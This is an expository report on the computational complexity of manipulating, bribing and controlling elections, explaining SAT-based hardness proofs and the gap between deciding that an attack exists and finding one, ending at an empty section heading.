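# Voting systems built from Boolean formulas: search versus decision in attacks on elections

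## Elections, attacks on them, and two kinds of computational question

Computational social choice is the branch of computer science that studies how groups make decisions, mostly by voting. Researchers in the field have long studied attacks on elections, which are attempts to change who wins by casting strategic votes, bribing voters, or altering who runs and who votes. They ask how much computation an attacker needs to learn whether a successful attack exists, and how much to find one. Some proofs encode a logical formula in an election, so that finding a successful attack also solves the formula. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) uses such proofs to show that, under a common assumption, it can be easy to tell that an attack exists but hard to find one.

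The subject grew out of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's proof in the 1970s that every non-dictatorial voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes gives a voter a reason to vote insincerely. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that such a rule is still safe in practice if finding a successful insincere vote takes too long. They compared this to cryptography, where a code can be breakable in principle as long as breaking it takes too much work.

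### Elections and winners

An election consists of a finite set of candidates and a collection of votes. Each vote here ranks all the candidates, without ties. An election system is a rule that takes the candidates and votes and returns a set of winners. In plurality, the most familiar system, the winners are the candidates that the most voters rank first.

Take three candidates and five voters. The names are invented, but the rankings come from an example in Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*:

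- two voters rank Ann > Ben > Cleo
- two voters rank Ben > Ann > Cleo
- one voter ranks Cleo > Ann > Ben

Ann and Ben have two first places each and Cleo has one, so plurality returns the set {Ann, Ben}. In this report, tied winners count as winners unless otherwise stated. In some of the literature, a winner must be *unique*.

The set of winners may also be empty. Pure social choice theory usually rules this out, but Hemaspaandra and colleagues point to a real case, the American Baseball Hall of Fame, which inducts only players whom at least 75 percent of the voting writers support. The writers elected nobody in 1945, 1950 and 1960. *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) also gives a technical reason to allow it. One standard attack splits the candidates into two groups and holds an election in each, so if only one candidate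 is running, one group is empty and its election has no winner.

Each candidate has a unique name. Under plurality, the result doesn't depend on what the names are, but the definition of an election system allows a rule to treat a candidate's name as data and let the result depend on it. This is a technicality for ordinary voting rules, but the constructions in later sections depend on it.

Each election system has a winner problem, which is to decide whether a given candidate is a winner of a given election. Under plurality, a simple count solves it. In 1876 Lewis Carroll proposed a system that elects whoever needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to beat every rival head to head. Later work showed that determining who has won under this system is computationally intractable, as *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010)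 recounts. Such a system resists attack because its winners are hard to determine, which is itself a flaw, so the interesting cases are systems whose winner problem is easy.

### Manipulation, bribery and control

Every attack comes in a constructive form, which aims to make a chosen candidate a winner, and a destructive form, which aims to stop a chosen candidate from winning. The standard models assume that the attacker knows how everyone else votes. This assumption deliberately favors the attacker, because an attack that is hard to compute with full information is no easier with less.

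In manipulation, one or more strategic voters choose their own votes. Suppose Cleo's one supporter, who prefers Ann to Ben, knows the other four ballots. A sincere vote leaves Ann and Ben tied. If this voter ranks Ann first instead, Ann has three first places and Ben loses. This is a successful destructive manipulation against Ben. Bartholdi and colleagues introduced manipulation as a computational problem in 1989. In *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) studied a system, used in several countries, that eliminates candidates one at a time and passes their votes on.

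In bribery, the attacker chooses up to a given number of existing votes and decides how to change them. Cleo can become a winner through a single bribe. If one of Ann's voters switches to Cleo, then Ben and Cleo have two first places each and Ann has one. To win alone, Cleo would need a second bribe. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, preprint 2006, journal version 2009) was the first study of the complexity of this attack. In its model, a voter may also have a price, or a weight that makes the vote count several times. The simplest version, in which all votes count equally and all bribes cost the same, is enough here.

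Control changes the structure of an election without changing the voters' preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced constructive control in 1992, and *Anyone but Him* added destructive control. The person in charge, called the chair, may add or delete voters or candidates, usually up to some limit. Deleting one of Ann's voters and one of Ben's leaves each of the three candidates with one first place, which makes Cleo a winner. Political counterparts include registration drives, voter suppression, spoiler candidates and pressure on candidates to withdraw.

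### Splitting an election in two

The remaining kinds of control turn a one-round election into a two-round one, and the chair's only choice is where to draw the line.

In partition of voters, the chair divides the voters into two groups. Each group holds a first-round election over all the candidates, and the candidates who advance meet in a final in which all the voters vote. Maushagen and Rothe, in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, call it a simplified model of gerrymandering. A sole first-round winner always advances. If several candidates tie for first, all of them advance under the *ties promote* rule and none advance under *ties eliminate*.

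In the five-voter election, the tie rule determines whether splitting the voters into two groups can make Cleo win. Suppose Cleo's supporter is alone in one group and the other four voters are in the other. Cleo wins the small group, and Ann and Ben tie in the large group with two votes each. If ties eliminate, Ann and Ben both drop out, leaving Cleo as the only finalist and the winner, even though four of the five voters ranked Cleo last. If ties promote, Ann and Ben both reach the final, where the count is again two, two and one, and Cleo loses. No other split helps Cleo when ties promote, because the group without Cleo's supporter always sends Ann or Ben to the final, and Cleo loses to either of them.

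In partition of candidates, the chair divides the candidates instead. One group holds a first round among all the voters; the other group has a bye, and its members go straight to the final. In each round a vote counts only as a ranking of the candidates who are present in that round. Another example from *Anyone but Him* has four candidates and seven voters:

- three voters rank Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora
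- two voters rank Ann > Dora > Ben > Cleo
- two voters rank Ben > Dora > Ann > Cleo

Cleo is the sole winner of this plurality election, with three first places to two each for Ann and Ben. A chair who wants to stop Cleo can put Ann and Cleo in a first round and give Ben and Dora a bye to the final. Ben's voters vote for Ann in the first round, so she beats Cleo four to three. Ann then wins the final against Ben and Dora.

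The outcome depends on who gets the bye. If the same split is reversed, so that Ann and Cleo get the bye, Ben beats Dora in the first round and meets them in the final. There Cleo gets three first places, Ann and Ben get two each, and Cleo is elected after all.

Run-off partition of candidates removes this asymmetry, since both groups hold a first round. Ann beats Cleo four to three, Ben beats Dora five to two, and Ann beats Ben five to two in the final. Cleo is eliminated whichever group the chair names first. No round is tied, so both tie rules give the same result.

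### Easy and hard questions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer, and theorists use it as a working definition of "easy". The winner problem for plurality is in P. Trying every possible attack does not take polynomial time. Twenty candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and there are more than 10^18 ways to assign each of sixty voters to one of two groups.

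NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Can this voter make Cleo a winner?" is in NP whenever the winner problem is in P, because the proof is a ballot that makes her win, and checking it means running the count. The question is in NP even if such a ballot is hard to find.

coNP is the mirror image, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is it true that no vote by this voter can make Cleo a winner?" is an example, since one successful ballot proves that the answer is no. Every question in P lies in both classes.

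SAT is the standard example of a question in NP. A Boolean formula combines variables, each true (1) or false (0), using "and", "or" and "not". SAT is the set of formulas that some assignment of values makes true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is in SAT because x = 1, y = 0 makes it true, while "x and not x" is not in SAT because no value of x makes it true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, far too many to go through, but checking any one of them is quick.

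Theorists use reductions to compare how hard questions are. A many-one reduction translates each instance of one question, in polynomial time, into an instance of another that has the same answer. For example, the winner problem translates into the bribery problem because "Is Cleo a winner?" has the same answer as "Can Cleo be a winner after at most zero bribes?" So if an election system's bribery problem is easy, its winner problem is easy too.

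A Turing reduction is more permissive. It solves one problem in polynomial time using an oracle for another, an imaginary black box that answers any instance of that second problem in a single step. It may query the oracle many times and choose each query based on earlier answers. For example, one can use an oracle for bribery to find the smallest number of bribes that makes Cleo a winner by asking whether zero bribes are enough, then one, then two, and stopping at the first "yes".

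Reductions also define the hardest questions in NP. A question in NP is NP-complete if every question in NP translates into it by a many-one reduction, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one such question would yield one for all of NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so are many questions about attacks on elections. Small details of the election rules can determine whether a question is NP-complete. For plurality and partition of voters with a unique winner as the goal, *Anyone but Him* gives a polynomial-time algorithm under ties eliminate and a proof of NP-completeness under ties promote. Roughly, when ties eliminate, at most one candidate survives from each group, so an algorithm can check every possible pair of finalists. When ties promote, almost any set of candidates might advance.

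### Knowing that an attack exists, and having it

All the questions in the last few paragraphs ask for a yes or a no. An attack on an election also poses a task whose answer is an object, such as a ballot or a list of voters to bribe. For manipulation by a single voter the two versions look like this:

| | Decision problem | Search problem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | the candidates, everyone else's votes, one voter who has yet to vote, and a candidate *p* | the same |
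| Task | say whether some vote by this voter makes *p* a winner | output a vote that makes *p* a winner, or report that there is none |

If several votes would succeed, any of them is a correct output. Bribery and each type of control also have decision and search versions, but the solution is a set of replacement votes or a partition rather than a single ballot.

Carleton and colleagues point out that a campaign manager wants to find an actual successful action, but nearly all the definitions in the literature are of decision problems, which have only yes-or-no answers. In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues called a voting scheme "easily manipulable" if a polynomial-time algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) still defines the 44 standard types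 of control as decision problems. These types cover eleven kinds of action, each constructive or destructive, and each with or without the requirement that the winner be unique.

Researchers study the decision problem partly for convenience, since P, NP and NP-completeness are defined for yes-or-no questions. It is also enough for proving an election system safe. A method that finds a successful vote whenever one exists also reveals whether one exists, so if the decision problem is hard, the search problem must be hard too. The problem arises when an easy decision problem is taken to show that a system is unsafe.

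In practice that inference has nearly always held, because the algorithms that answer the decision problem do so by constructing the attack. The greedy procedure in the 1989 paper is typical. Suppose three candidates compete under the Borda count, where a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none. Three voters have ranked Ann > Cleo > Ben, Ann > Ben > Cleo and Cleo > Ann > Ben, which gives Ann five points, Cleo three and Ben one. A fourth voter wants Cleo to win. The procedure puts Cleo first, which brings her to five points, and then fills second place with a candidate who would not overtake her. Ann would, because one more point would give her six, so Ben goes second and Ann last. The finished ballot, Cleo > Ben > Ann, leaves Cleo and Ann tied for the win at five points each. If no remaining candidate fits at some step, the procedure reports that Cleo cannot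 win. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this report is always correct for a broad family of rules, including plurality and Borda, so for those rules one run of the procedure solves both the decision problem and the search problem.

Some authors recognized that deciding whether an attack can succeed is different from finding the attack. *Anyone but Him* calls a system "vulnerable" if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether control is possible, and "certifiably-vulnerable" if one can also produce the chair's best action. But every system that the paper proves vulnerable is also certifiably vulnerable.

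An algorithm that answers yes or no need not build a ballot, however. It could in principle detect, from some feature of the election, that a winning vote must exist, without revealing the vote. A manipulator might then try to find the vote by asking the algorithm a series of well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If some polynomial-time procedure of this sort always succeeds, search *reduces to* decision, and whenever it is easy to decide whether a successful attack exists, it is also easy to find one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues asked in 2012 for which attacks this is guaranteed under every election system, and whether there can instead be a system, with winners that are easy to compute, under which an attacker can always find out quickly whether a successful attack exists but has no quick way of finding one.

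## How a formula is written into an election to make manipulation hard

Proofs that manipulation is NP-complete usually give a many-one reduction from SAT, which turns any formula into an election where a strategic voter can make their favorite candidate win exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Ordinarily, the prover takes the voting rule as given and designs only the candidates and the votes.

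A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "x" or "not x". In the standard form used here, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" has two clauses. Of its four possible assignments, the two that give x and y different values satisfy it.

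### A tie-break from chess

The 1989 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues contains a proof of this kind for second-order Copeland. The ordinary Copeland rule compares each pair of candidates by majority vote, and a candidate's score is their wins minus their losses. A voter can easily manipulate this rule with the greedy procedure from the same paper. Second-order Copeland breaks ties for the top score in favor of the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. The international and United States chess federations used this tie-break or close variants of it.

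The greedy procedure fails because, under the tie-break, a move that looks helpful can hurt the voter's favorite. If a voter moves a candidate up the ballot, that candidate may win another contest, which improves the tie-break total of every rival who has beaten him.

The proof starts from 3,4-SAT, a restricted version of SAT in which every clause contains exactly three different variables and every variable appears in exactly four clauses. This version is still NP-complete, and its regularity makes the scores easier to balance. The election has one candidate for each clause, two for each variable (one for each literal), and the favorite, *c*. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literal candidates in its clause and lost to all other literal candidates. The only undecided contests are between the two literals of the same variable, x and "not x".

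Extra candidates, called fillers, adjust the scores so that *c* and all the clause candidates share first place on the ordinary Copeland score however the undecided contests turn out. The tie-break total of *c* doesn't depend on those contests either, and every clause candidate's total starts three points below it. A clause candidate gains one point each time a literal candidate that it has beaten wins an undecided contest, so it draws level with *c* only if all three of those literal candidates win.

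If we count a literal as true when its candidate *loses*, then *c* is the sole winner exactly when every clause contains a true literal, that is, when the results of the undecided contests form a satisfying assignment.

The argument so far is about tournaments. As a corollary, the paper shows that before the last round of a chess tournament, it can be hard to work out whether any set of results would give a certain player the title. The paper then turns the tournament into an election by showing that a polynomial number of ballots can produce any pattern of wins and ties among the candidates, with a margin of exactly two votes in every decided contest. One more ballot breaks every tie but can't overturn a two-vote margin. Since no candidate is in more than one tied pair, the strategic voter can order each pair as she likes without affecting the others. With *n* variables, her single ballot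 can produce any of the 2^*n* assignments.

The recipe turns even the smallest possible 3,4-SAT formula, which has three variables and four clauses, into an election with 132 candidates, 120 of them fillers, and more than 17,000 voters. The size of the election still grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, which is sufficient for the proof.

### One extra round

In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) remarked that second-order Copeland is hard to manipulate solely because of its tie-breaking rule. The only other rule they listed as hard for a single manipulator was the single transferable vote. They proposed making familiar, easily manipulated rules hard to manipulate with one small change to each, reasoning that voters would accept a modified version of a known rule more readily than a new one.

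A *preround* is an elimination round added to the original voting rule. The organizers pair up the candidates and publish the pairings before anyone votes. In each pair, the candidate whom more voters rank higher survives. If the number of candidates is odd, one advances without being paired. The organizers then apply the original rule to the same ballots, with the eliminated candidates removed, to pick the winner.

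Here is their reduction for plurality, applied to "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". The strategic voter wants to elect Cleo. The other candidates are:

- four literal candidates, X, not-X, Y and not-Y
- two clause candidates, K1 for "x or y" and K2 for "not x or not y"
- three dummies, whom every other voter ranks at the bottom

In the preround X meets not-X, and Y meets not-Y. Cleo, K1 and K2 each meet a dummy and so are certain to survive. Apart from the strategic voter there are 34 voters. With the dummies left out, their ballots are:

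- 10 voters rank Cleo > literal candidates > K1 > K2
- 8 voters rank K1 > K2 > literal candidates > Cleo
- 8 voters rank K2 > K1 > literal candidates > Cleo
- 4 voters rank X > Y > K1 > not-X > not-Y > K2 > Cleo
- 4 voters rank not-X > not-Y > K2 > X > Y > K1 > Cleo

In each group of ten or eight voters, half rank the literal candidates X > Y > not-X > not-Y, and the other half rank them not-X > not-Y > X > Y. As a result, X ties with not-X and Y ties with not-Y, each by 17 votes to 17.

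The strategic voter's ballot breaks both ties. If she votes Cleo > X > not-Y > not-X > Y > K1 > K2, with the dummies last, then X and not-Y each survive by 18 votes to 17. In this construction a literal is true if its candidate *survives*, so her ballot represents x = 1, y = 0. She could produce any of the other three assignments just as easily.

The plurality count among the survivors depends on the eight voters in the last two groups. The four who begin with X and Y vote for one of those two as long as at least one is left. If both are gone, their votes pass to K1. In the same way, the four who begin with not-X and not-Y vote for K2 if both of those have dropped out. The table gives the first places from the 34 other voters:

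| Surviving literals | Assignment | Cleo | K1 | K2 | Both literals together | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | x = 1, y = 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 4 | K2 |
| X, not-Y | x = 1, y = 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Cleo |
| not-X, Y | x = 0, y = 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Cleo |
| not-X, not-Y | x = 0, y = 0 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 4 | K1 |

Cleo wins in the two rows where the assignment satisfies the formula. In the other two rows, one clause has no true literal, and the candidate for that clause gets four extra votes and beats her. The strategic voter's first place adds only one vote to a candidate's total, which can't change the winner because the gaps that decide the election are all at least two votes.

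For any formula with *m* clauses, Cleo always gets 4*m* + 2 votes from the other voters. A clause candidate gets 4*m* if at least one of the clause's literals has survived and 4*m* + 4 if none has. The election needs 4*m*² + 8*m* + 2 ballots besides the strategic one, so the recipe runs in polynomial time.

Under plain plurality, only the top line of a ballot counts, so a manipulator puts her favorite there. The preround makes the rest of the ballot count too, because the order of the two candidates in each pair now decides who takes part in the second round. Deciding whether a winning ballot exists becomes NP-complete. Such a ballot encodes a satisfying assignment, but because the decision question is already hard, this kind of proof cannot show that search is harder than decision.

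Conitzer and Sandholm state the argument as a template. For a given rule, it is enough to find votes that leave every pair of literals tied and that, whatever single ballot someone adds, make the favorite win exactly when each clause still has a surviving literal. They give such votes for Borda and for maximin, a rule that scores candidates by their worst head-to-head result. The maximin scores, 16*m* + 2 for the favorite and 16*m* or 16*m* + 4 for a clause candidate, closely resemble the plurality counts. The template also covers the single transferable vote, which was already hard to manipulate without a preround.

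All these proofs require the number of candidates to grow with the formula. With five candidates, for example, a manipulator can test all 120 possible ballots. The proofs hold even for a single manipulator whose vote weighs the same as everyone else's.

### Drawing the pairs later

The same paper obtains stronger results by changing when the organizers announce the pairings. If they draw the pairs at random after collecting the votes, the manipulator can only ask whether some ballot gives her favorite at least a certain probability of winning. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, which is more demanding than deciding whether a solution exists.

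The proof encodes the problem of counting the ways to pair everyone in one group of *k* people with someone in a second group of *k*, using only pairs on a given list. All these people and Cleo are candidates in the election. A member of the first group beats a member of the second head to head exactly when the list permits the pair. The votes are set so that Cleo wins only if the preround removes the entire second group. She loses to every member of that group, so she needs the bye, and each of them has to meet someone from the first group who beats him.

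With two people in each group, there are five candidates and 15 equally likely schedules. If the list permits all four pairs, Cleo wins under two of these schedules, so her chance is 2/15. If the list leaves out one pair, she wins under only one schedule, and her chance falls to 1/15. For large groups, computing her chance means counting the matchings.

The obstacle in the matching construction differs from the one in the SAT reduction. No single ballot changes any of the relevant results, so the manipulator cannot affect Cleo's chance and has no better vote to find. The problem is hard because that chance is hard to compute.

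In the third timing, the organizers alternate between drawing pairs and asking voters about them, and the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

The proof again uses pairs of literal candidates. For some variables, the two literals are tied and the manipulator decides which one survives, as before. For the others, a random draw matches one literal candidate with a dummy, so it survives, and the other with a strong opponent, so it drops out. Random draws and the manipulator's choices alternate, starting with a draw, and each sets one variable. The manipulator tries to maximize the probability that the final assignment satisfies the formula. This game against chance was already known to be PSPACE-complete. The order of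 draws and questions in the proof is intricate, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the hardness carries over to any broader family of procedures that includes this one.

### How much the prover may design

The prover has less freedom in the Copeland proof than in the preround proof. The second-order Copeland rule already existed, so the prover could choose only the candidates and votes, which explains the 120 fillers. Conitzer and Sandholm allowed themselves to add a stage to a familiar rule. An organization could still adopt the modified rule, and the candidates' names still don't affect the result, since only the prover thinks of one candidate as "x" and another as a clause.

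A runoff is another way to add a stage. Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections*, studied elections where tied winners face a second election under the same rule. North Carolina and many districts of California settled tied general elections this way, with plurality in both rounds. Under veto, each voter gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last. A coalition can compute a manipulation of veto in polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete with a runoff. For a rule that gives a point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot, manipulation becomes NP-complete with a runoff even for a single manipulator.

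The prover can also invent the whole voting rule. The rule may decode the ballots or the candidates' names into a formula and an assignment, evaluate the formula on that assignment, and use the result to choose the winners. The winner problem stays easy because evaluating a formula is quick. The prover doesn't need fillers or delicate score gaps.

A theorem about an invented rule can answer questions about all election systems, since one odd rule is enough to refute a claim about every rule. But it has little bearing on plurality or Borda, and critics can fairly call invented rules artificial. Fitzsimmons and colleagues studied both invented and well-known rules. With invented rules, they showed that adding a runoff can make manipulation harder or easier, so no general law connects manipulation with and without a runoff. Among the well-known rules they studied, they found several for which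 a runoff makes manipulation harder and none for which it makes manipulation easier.

### A rule that separates bribery from manipulation

Faliszewski and colleagues invented a rule of this sort to find out whether manipulation could ever be harder than bribery. Bribery looks harder, since the briber has to choose which voters to pay as well as how they should vote. Approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, fits that expectation. Manipulators just approve their favorite and nobody else, but deciding whether a given number of bribes is enough is NP-complete.

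Under the invented rule, each ballot encodes a string of zeros and ones. The ballot is split into consecutive pairs from the top, and each pair gives a 1 if it is in alphabetical order and a 0 if it is reversed. For example, the ballot Ann > Ben > Dora > Cleo encodes 10. A string that starts with 1 represents a problem, such as a formula, and a string that starts with 0 represents a proposed solution, such as an assignment.

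The rule lets either everyone win or no one. Everyone wins if there are exactly three voters and one of these conditions holds:

- all three strings start with the same digit
- exactly one string starts with 1, and at least one of the other two contains a correct solution to its problem

A manipulator can face one ballot that contains a formula and another that contains an assignment that does not satisfy it. If her string starts with 1, the first digits are split two to one and neither condition holds. She can make someone win only by writing down a satisfying assignment, so manipulation is NP-complete.

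Bribery is much easier than manipulation because a briber can replace the ballot that contains the formula, whereas a manipulator has to solve the formula. If there are three voters and nobody is winning, the first digits of their strings must be split two to one. A single bribe can change the odd voter's first digit to match the other two, and everyone wins when all three strings start with the same digit.

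The paper acknowledges that the system is not natural. But unless P = NP, the system rules out a general method for translating manipulation problems into bribery problems of the simplest type. If voters have individual prices, such a method exists for every election system. The manipulators' votes cost nothing, all other votes cost one unit, and the briber has a budget of zero.

### Voters who take turns

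Formulas can also appear in the candidates' names. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) studies elections in which people vote one after another. When a manipulator's turn comes, she knows the earlier votes but not the later ones. She must determine whether she can cast a vote that guarantees her coalition an acceptable winner however later opponents vote, given that her remaining allies can react when they vote.

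The invented rule checks whether the alphabetically first candidate's name encodes a formula whose variables come in numbered blocks. If it doesn't, every candidate loses. Otherwise, with the voters in alphabetical order by name, the first voter's ballot sets the variables in the first block, the second voter's ballot sets those in the second, and so on. Each variable takes up two of the remaining candidates on the ballot, and their order gives its value. If the resulting assignment satisfies the formula, every candidate wins, and if not, every candidate loses.

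Suppose the first candidate's name encodes "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", with x in the first block and y in the second, and the other candidates are Ann and Ben. A voter sets a variable to 1 by ranking Ann above Ben, and to 0 by ranking Ben above Ann. If a manipulator votes first and an opponent second, the manipulator can't succeed, because the opponent can give y the same value as x and make the formula false. If the opponent votes first, the manipulator sees the value of x and gives y the opposite value, which makes the formula true, so everyone wins. Although the formula is satisfiable in both cases, the manipulator's success depends on who votes last.

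With many voters, the manipulators' question takes the form "is there a choice for the first block such that, for every choice for the second, there is a choice for the third ...?" A formula with such a prefix is called a *quantified* formula, and deciding whether it is true is PSPACE-complete. Online manipulation under the invented rule is therefore PSPACE-complete, even though finding the winner only requires evaluating the formula. If at most *k* manipulators have yet to vote, the problem can be complete for level 2*k* of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP in which each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

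These results show how hard online manipulation can get, but it may be much easier under ordinary rules. Under plurality, the problem is in P, even with weighted votes, as long as a tied win counts as a win. The remaining manipulators vote for the acceptable candidate who has the most support so far, and counting the votes shows whether that candidate still wins if all the later opponents vote for the same rival.

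*Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013) found a similar contrast for elections in which a chair and a group of strategic voters both try to influence the outcome. When they work against each other, the paper gives upper bounds as high as the second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and it uses artificial voting rules to show that these bounds can't be lowered in general. But for some of the most important real-world systems, control is just as easy with the strategic voters as without them.

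### Combining rules

Different familiar voting rules resist different types of control, in the sense that the chair's problem is NP-hard. In *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) showed that one system can resist all twenty types that were standard at the time and still have an easy winner problem. They built it by combining plurality, the Condorcet rule (which elects only a candidate who beats every rival head to head) and a third rule made for the purpose.

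The preround runs two procedures in sequence, whereas the hybrid system applies one of three rules. It treats the candidates' names as numbers and uses them to select the rule. A hard case for any of the three can therefore become a hard case for the hybrid. This is difficult to arrange because control changes who is running and who votes, so the selection method must still work after the chair adds, deletes or partitions candidates or voters.

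In the bribery and online constructions, the yes-or-no question is hard because any formula may appear in a ballot or a name, including one that no assignment satisfies. But a prover who writes the voting rule can also restrict which formulas count, by making every candidate lose if the formula is not of the right kind. Hemaspaandra and colleagues did this in their work on search and decision, where the yes-or-no question had to stay easy.

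## Formulas known to be satisfiable whose solutions are hard to find

To keep the yes-or-no question easy and the search hard, the prover needs a set of formulas that are easy to recognize as satisfiable but hard to satisfy. SAT as a whole won't work, because anyone who could quickly tell whether a formula is satisfiable could also quickly find a satisfying assignment.

### Solving a formula with yes-or-no questions

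Suppose we have an oracle for SAT and want to satisfy "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)". We can fix the variables one at a time:

1. Ask about the formula as it stands. The oracle answers yes, so there is a solution to look for.
2. Set x = 1. The clause "x or y" is now true and drops out, and "not x or z" shrinks to "z", which leaves "z and (not y or not z)". The oracle answers yes, so some solution has x = 1, and we keep that value.
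3. Set y = 1 as well. This leaves "z and not z", and the oracle answers no. Since a solution with x = 1 exists and none has y = 1, y must be 0. The formula is now just "z".
4. Set z = 1. The oracle answers yes.

The procedure finds the solution x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 in four questions. For a formula with 100 variables, it needs at most 101. The example's only other solution is x = 0, y = 1, z = 0, which the procedure finds if it tries 0 before 1.

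The method works because fixing a variable in a formula leaves another formula, which the oracle can also decide. Theorists call this property self-reducibility. It means that search reduces to decision for SAT, without any unproved assumption.

### The same method for NP-complete attacks

Fixing part of a ballot or a partition doesn't usually leave a smaller election of the same kind, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Jenner and Torán, in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*, describe a version that works for every problem in NP. It builds the solution as a string from left to right, checking at each step whether the part built so far extends to a complete solution. Deciding this is also in NP, because the missing part is a short proof of "yes".

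Partition of voters under plurality, when ties promote and the goal is a unique winner, is one of the NP-complete problems from *Anyone but Him*. Suppose the chair has an oracle that only decides whether a given election has a successful partition. After confirming that one exists, the chair would like to ask whether there is a successful partition with the first voter in group one.

The oracle can't answer a question of that form directly, but the question is in NP, so the chair can translate it into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. Since the partition problem is NP-complete, the chair can then translate the formula into an election that has a successful partition exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The chair asks the oracle about that election. If the answer is no, the chair puts the first voter in group two and moves on to the second voter.

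With sixty voters this takes 61 questions. The elections in the questions may have other candidates and many more voters than the original, but their size is still polynomial, so the procedure runs in polynomial time.

If the winner problem is in P, the same chain of translations works for any attack whose decision problem is NP-complete. Carleton and colleagues use a theorem of this kind for several types of destructive control under plurality and veto. Because these decision problems are NP-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a successful partition would yield one for SAT, and vice versa.

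So an NP-completeness proof shows that search and decision are either both easy or both hard. An attack can be easy to detect but hard to find only if its decision problem is *not* NP-complete, and the hardness of the search must then come from something other than NP-completeness.

Deciding whether a number is composite is easy, but finding its factors seems to be hard. *Search versus Decision*, a 2019 post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses composite numbers as an example of this apparent gap between decision and search. For instance, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't produce a factor.

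Jenner and Torán write that in all natural cases an algorithm for deciding whether a solution exists also leads to a solution. Composite numbers look like a natural exception. The blog post also mentions Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has one, so the decision problem is trivial, but finding one appears to be hard. *Relativized NP search problems and propositional proof systems* notes that a search problem seems to have no equivalent decision problem when every instance has a solution.

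### The Borodin-Demers theorem

The Borodin-Demers theorem produces a gap of this kind for Boolean formulas. If P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, then there is a set B of formulas such that:

- a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a given formula is in B
- every formula in B is satisfiable
- no polynomial-time algorithm outputs a satisfying assignment for every formula in B

Such a set is called a *Borodin-Demers set*, and the *Borodin-Demers condition* is the statement that one exists. Some formulas in B may be easy to solve, but every polynomial-time algorithm fails on infinitely many formulas in B. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, adding a table of their solutions would give a polynomial-time algorithm that solves all of B.

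Formulas that are obviously satisfiable tend to have obvious solutions. For example, if F is any formula and w is a new variable, setting w = 0 satisfies "not w or F". Jenner and Torán use this formula to show that finding a *particular* solution can be hard. It has a solution with w = 1 exactly when F is satisfiable, so an efficient way to find the largest solution, read as a binary number that starts with w, would also decide SAT efficiently. For a Borodin-Demers set, finding any solution at all has to be hard.

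### Questions with proofs for both answers

NP ∩ coNP is the class of decision problems for which every correct answer, yes or no, has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The assumption P ≠ NP ∩ coNP means at least one of these problems has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The best-known candidate is the factoring question "Does N have a prime factor below K?" Take N = 91. For K = 10 the answer is yes, and the proof is the number 7, which is prime, is below 10 and divides 91. For K = 6 the answer is no, and the proof is the complete factorization, 7 × 13. Checking it means multiplying the two numbers, confirming that both are prime, and seeing that neither is below 6. Testing whether a number is prime takes polynomial time, so both kinds of proof are quick to check, even for numbers with thousands of digits.

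If this question were in P, factoring would be easy. For 91, the answers for K = 10 and K = 6 show that the smallest prime factor is between 6 and 9. Asking about K = 8 (yes) and then K = 7 (no) leaves only 7. Each question roughly halves the remaining range, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of digits. Hence, if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, P ≠ NP ∩ coNP. The theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, which could hold even if factoring turned out to be easy.

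### Writing the formula

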